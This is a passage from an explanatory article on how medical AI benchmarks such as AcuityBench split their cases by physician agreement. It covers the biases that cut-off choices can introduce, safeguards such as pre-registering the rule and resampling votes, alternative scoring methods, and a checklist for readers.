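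*Consensus between healthcare professionals on the "appropriateness" of attendances* (Prendergast, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) compared how five professions judged 77 visits to a Dublin emergency department. The emergency consultant called 35% of the visits inappropriate and the trainee emergency specialist 31%, against 22% for a paramedic, 13% for a nurse manager and 12% for a GP. The two emergency doctors gave similar figures, as we would expect if specialty matters. But only one person represented each profession, and the visits came from the same census as the Irish study above, so this is not independent confirmation.

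In Japan, by contrast, *The level of agreement regarding patient disposition between emergency physicians and consultants* (Iwata, Yamanaka and Kitagawa, 2013) found that emergency physicians and the specialists they consulted agreed on where the patient should go in 95% of 1,215 cases. Most of these decisions were probably easy, since the hospitals admitted 88% of the patients. The doctors could also examine the patients and talk to each other, unlike a panel reading a stranger's post.

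Specialty probably affects the threshold, but these studies can't separate its effect well from differences between individuals. If the pattern in the national Irish pair held for AcuityBench, adding family doctors would move some labels from C to D. That would raise the scores of models that lean towards urgency, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and lower the scores of those that lean away from it, such as GPT-5-mini. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* cites a 2026 pathology study by Shamshoian and colleagues in which an AI's measured accuracy also depended heavily on who sat on the reference panel.

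Agreement between specialties may also be better evidence than agreement within one. In the study by Cummins and colleagues, hospitals admitted 47% of the patients whose visits the GP and the consultant both rated as appropriate, and none of the 15 whose visits both rated as inappropriate. Hospitals admitted 23% of patients when only the consultant rated the visit as inappropriate. Fifteen patients are too few to settle the matter, but the GPs seem to have caught some cases that the consultants would have dismissed.

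### How honest choices can bias a result

A team can bias its benchmark without meaning to. In the example of models X and Y, every cut-off can be defended. Unanimous labels are the most reliable, a wider subset gives more cases, and real patients also have problems that physicians disagree about. A team that has already seen the scores will probably find the argument for its preferred result a little more convincing.

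Moving hard cases out of the accuracy test has a similar effect. X's score rises from 83.2% to 89.0% when the three-to-two cases are removed, and readers could mistake that rise for progress if a new version of the benchmark were released alongside a new model. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* reports that researchers have criticised tests of symptom checkers because the written cases describe idealised and unambiguous problems. A strict cut-off makes an accuracy test more open to the same criticism.

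Reviewing only a model's errors causes a subtler bias. X is wrong on 24 of the 300 unanimous cases. Suppose the builders reread those 24, decide that eight are ambiguous and move them out of the unanimous set. X's score rises from 92% to 94.5% (276 out of 292). The eight decisions may all be right, but nobody reread the cases X got right, some of which may have equally doubtful labels. A fair review would cover a random sample of all the cases, and the reviewers would not see the models' answers.

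A developer can also report only one of the subsets. X's developer would advertise accuracy on settled cases, and Y's might emphasise performance on disputed ones. Both results would be true, but neither would show where the other model is better.

Nothing suggests that Linzmayer and colleagues adjusted their rule to favour a model. They applied one formula to the physicians' votes and reported both subsets, which rules out most of these problems. But they don't report whether they chose 0.75 before or after testing the models, and readers can't check.

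### Safeguards and their costs

The easiest safeguard is to publish the rule, with a date, before testing any model. The main risk is that a rule written in advance works badly on real votes, so a builder should first try it on a small pilot set and leave those cases out of the final benchmark. Stating the purpose of the cut-off also helps. For example, a builder who wants reproducible labels could use the pilot to find a rule under which a second panel usually gives the same label.

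*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* shows the value of setting a success criterion in advance. The paper tested whether a difference between two conditions could be estimated more reliably than the level in either one. It set the criterion before fitting the statistical models to simulated data. The error in the difference had to be smaller than the error in the levels in at least 12 of 16 tests, and typically no more than half as large. The claim passed, with 14 of the 16 tests in its favour. Fixing the criterion also made the two failures easy to see, and both came from the same kind of violated assumption.

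Builders should also release every physician's vote. This takes almost no extra work and lets anyone redo the split under another rule. Lionetti and colleagues recommend it for medical datasets in general, and suggest that researchers could use the votes to check whether disagreement is more common for some groups of patients. They also note possible privacy, ethical and legal problems. AcuityBench's physicians are named as co-authors, so even votes labelled with codes instead of names might reveal how one of them judges patients.

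Reporting accuracy at several cut-offs takes only a few more lines of analysis. The builder should name one cut-off in advance as the main result, so that developers can't each quote their most flattering number. Scores for separate groups are even more useful than running totals. In the table at the start of this section, they show that X is better on the unanimous cases and Y on the rest, which their tie at 83.2% hides. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results this way whenever experts score poorly, along with the number of cases in each group and the number of physicians who rated each case.

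#### Resampling the votes

A builder can estimate how much the results depend on the particular votes by drawing five votes at random from each case's original five, allowing repeats, and then redoing the split and the scores. The spread of a model's scores over 1,000 repetitions shows how unstable its score is. A case with votes of A, C, C, C and C would move to the consensus subset in about 33% of repetitions.

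Resampling needs no new ratings, but it underestimates how much the results depend on the panel. A unanimous case always stays in the same group because there are no dissenting votes to draw. If 10% of physicians would dissent on a case, 59% of five-person panels would contain no dissenter, and resampling would then treat the case as certain. Builders could also check the influence of individual physicians by removing one at a time from the whole benchmark, which would take 20 reruns for AcuityBench.

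#### Recruiting a second panel

Only new physicians can show how a different panel would have voted, but they don't need to rate every case. In *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of a disorder of the passage between the middle ear and the back of the nose, researchers divided six experts into two panels and randomly split the patients between them. They had both panels assess 20 patients to measure how well the panels agreed.

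AcuityBench could do this with 60 cases, half from each subset. Five emergency physicians from another hospital and five family doctors would each rate every case, giving 600 ratings, or 18% of the number originally collected. The first group's ratings would show the effect of changing the hospital, and comparing the two groups would give some idea of the effect of specialty. If 20% of the cases changed subset, that estimate would have a standard error of about 5 points, which is rough but good enough to distinguish a fairly stable split from one that a new panel would largely redraw.

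### Scoring without a cut-off

#### Probabilistic labels

A builder can avoid sorting the cases at all by using the share of physicians who chose each answer as the label. Lionetti and colleagues do this for yes-or-no findings with a version of AUROC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases. Ordinary AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. In their version, a case that 60% of experts called positive counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one:

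soft AUROC = Σ pⱼ(1 − pᵢ) / (n⁺n⁻)

The sum runs over every pair in which the model ranks case j above case i. Here p is the share of experts who called the case positive, n⁺ is the sum of those shares, and n⁻ is the sum of the remaining shares.

Suppose all five experts see a disease on the first image, three see it on the second and none see it on the third. Under majority labels, the first two images are positive. One model ranks the images first, second, third, and another ranks them second, first, third. Both have a perfect ordinary AUROC of 1. With the soft version, n⁺ is 1.6 and n⁻ is 1.4. The first model scores 2.0/2.24, or 0.89, and the second scores 1.6/2.24, or 0.71, because it ranked a disputed image above one all five experts agreed on. The first model's ranking is the best one, but it still scores less than 1, so readers need to know the maximum.

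Lionetti and colleagues also resampled the experts' labels and found that the soft measures ranked models more consistently than the ordinary ones. This makes sense because one changed vote shifts a label's share of the votes by only a fifth but can change which label has the majority.

The method is designed for yes-or-no questions. With more than two possible answers, researchers have to compare them in pairs or test each one against all the others combined. For AcuityBench, they could ask whether a case needs the emergency department and use the share of the model's five answers that were D as the score. That would measure how well the model recognises emergencies, but not whether it can tell a two-day problem from a two-week one.

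Elangovan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Stutz and colleagues, which found that ignoring uncertainty in the labels makes models look better at dermatology than they are. But Elangovan and colleagues argue that even with probabilistic labels, a divided panel can't separate experts from guessers well. That is too strong, since a model that can tell a 60–40 case from a 50–50 one will beat a guesser if there are enough cases. With only five votes per case, though, it is very hard to tell a 60–40 case from a 50–50 one.

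#### Treating agreement as a continuous measure

*Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (September 2026) uses votes from the St. Gallen conference, where breast cancer specialists vote on questions that the evidence doesn't settle. Four models answered 81 of these questions, and between 61 and 69 specialists had voted on each. The researchers didn't divide the questions into settled and disputed. They measured the strength of the panel's agreement as

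100 × (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where P is the share of specialists who chose the most popular answer and k is the number of possible answers. The result is 0 when the top answer has no more votes than an even split would give it and 100 when the panel is unanimous. If 60% choose the top answer, the strength is 20 with two options and 40 with three.

Each extra point of panel agreement multiplied the odds that a model would match the panel's first choice by 1.04 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.06). If a model had a 50% chance of matching on a question, 20 more points would raise that chance to about 69%. The models matched the panel less than half the time where agreement was weak and 75% to 100% of the time where it was nearly unanimous. A single cut-off would not have shown this gradual change.

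The analysis still has to allow for guessing. On two-option questions, the models matched the panel 65.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing, a difference that could be due to chance. On questions with five or more options, they matched it only 42.6% of the time, but that was clearly better than the 18.8% expected from guessing.

The researchers also assumed that stronger agreement helps every model by the same factor. Under that assumption, the models' curves can never cross, so an analysis like theirs would miss the reversal between X and Y. They would have to let the effect of agreement differ between models to look for a reversal, and 81 questions are probably too few to estimate those differences precisely.

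AcuityBench's panels are too small to get the full benefit of this method. When 60% of physicians would choose an answer, the observed share has a standard error of about 6 points in a panel of 65 and about 22 points in a panel of five.

The St. Gallen study also shows why scoring models on agreement with the panel is not enough for disputed questions. On 40 questions, at least two of the four models did not choose the panel's top answer. An oncologist on the research team reviewed the models' reasoning on these questions and found knowledge gaps in 18 of them. In seven scenarios, for instance, no model mentioned an important trial of a drug for preventing relapse. The oncologist judged the models' answers to the other 22 defensible or well supported by the evidence. One reviewer's opinion is limited evidence, but it suggests that a model can be plainly wrong on a question that divides experts,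 and that neither the panel's top answer nor the spread of its votes will reliably reveal the error.

#### Modelling the physicians

A third approach, described in *STABLEVAL* (2026), estimates how strict, lenient or reliable each judge is and how ambiguous each item is, then uses both estimates to score the AI systems. A strict physician's vote for "monitor at home" would then count as stronger evidence than the same vote from a lenient one.

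But such methods replace one visible cut-off with several assumptions that are harder to see. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* estimated how often an AI would agree with a new reader about cell nuclei in breast cancer images. The estimate was about 53% under one statistical model and 58% under another, which assumed that the AI and the readers found some of the same nuclei hard to detect. Across all the assumptions tested, it ranged from 41% to 65%. The paper also compared two ways of collecting the readers' labels, and their estimates differed by no more than about 1 point under every assumption tested. Both estimates were for the same AI, so this doesn't show that a ranking of different models would be equally stable.

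### The case for a simple split

A split is easier to understand and check than these methods. A hospital manager can understand "85% correct on cases where physicians largely agreed" without knowing any statistics, and a physician can read the cases behind the number and object to particular labels. Few people could interpret or check a soft AUROC of 0.89 in the same way.

The two subsets also test different skills, and a single score across all cases would combine those skills even if it weighted every vote perfectly.

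With only five votes per case, the more elaborate methods have little extra information to use. For most benchmarks of this size, the best choice is probably to keep the split, choose the cut-off in advance, and report accuracy separately for unanimous, four-to-one and three-to-two votes. If a model leads in all three groups, the exact cut-off hardly matters. If it doesn't, its lead depends on how much the physicians agreed, which a single score would hide.

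### A checklist for readers

Researchers who use expert panels to judge diagnostic tests have long seen the need for better reporting. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed published studies and recommended what each should disclose. *The LEADING guideline* has since set reporting standards for expert panels, on the grounds that existing guidelines were not sufficient. Readers of a benchmark that splits its cases by physician agreement can start with these questions:

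- How many physicians rated each case, what are their specialties, and do they all work in the same place?
- Did the builders publish the cut-off before they tested any model, and do they give a reason for it?
- Which patterns of votes count as consensus? Look especially for three-to-two splits and lone dissenters.
- How many cases did the builders exclude or label by another method, so that they never faced the rule?
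- Does the ranking of the models stay the same at other cut-offs, and on unanimous cases alone?
- Do the builders report both subsets, with the number of cases in each?
- What would another physician score on the same cases?
- Can outsiders get the individual votes and redo the split?
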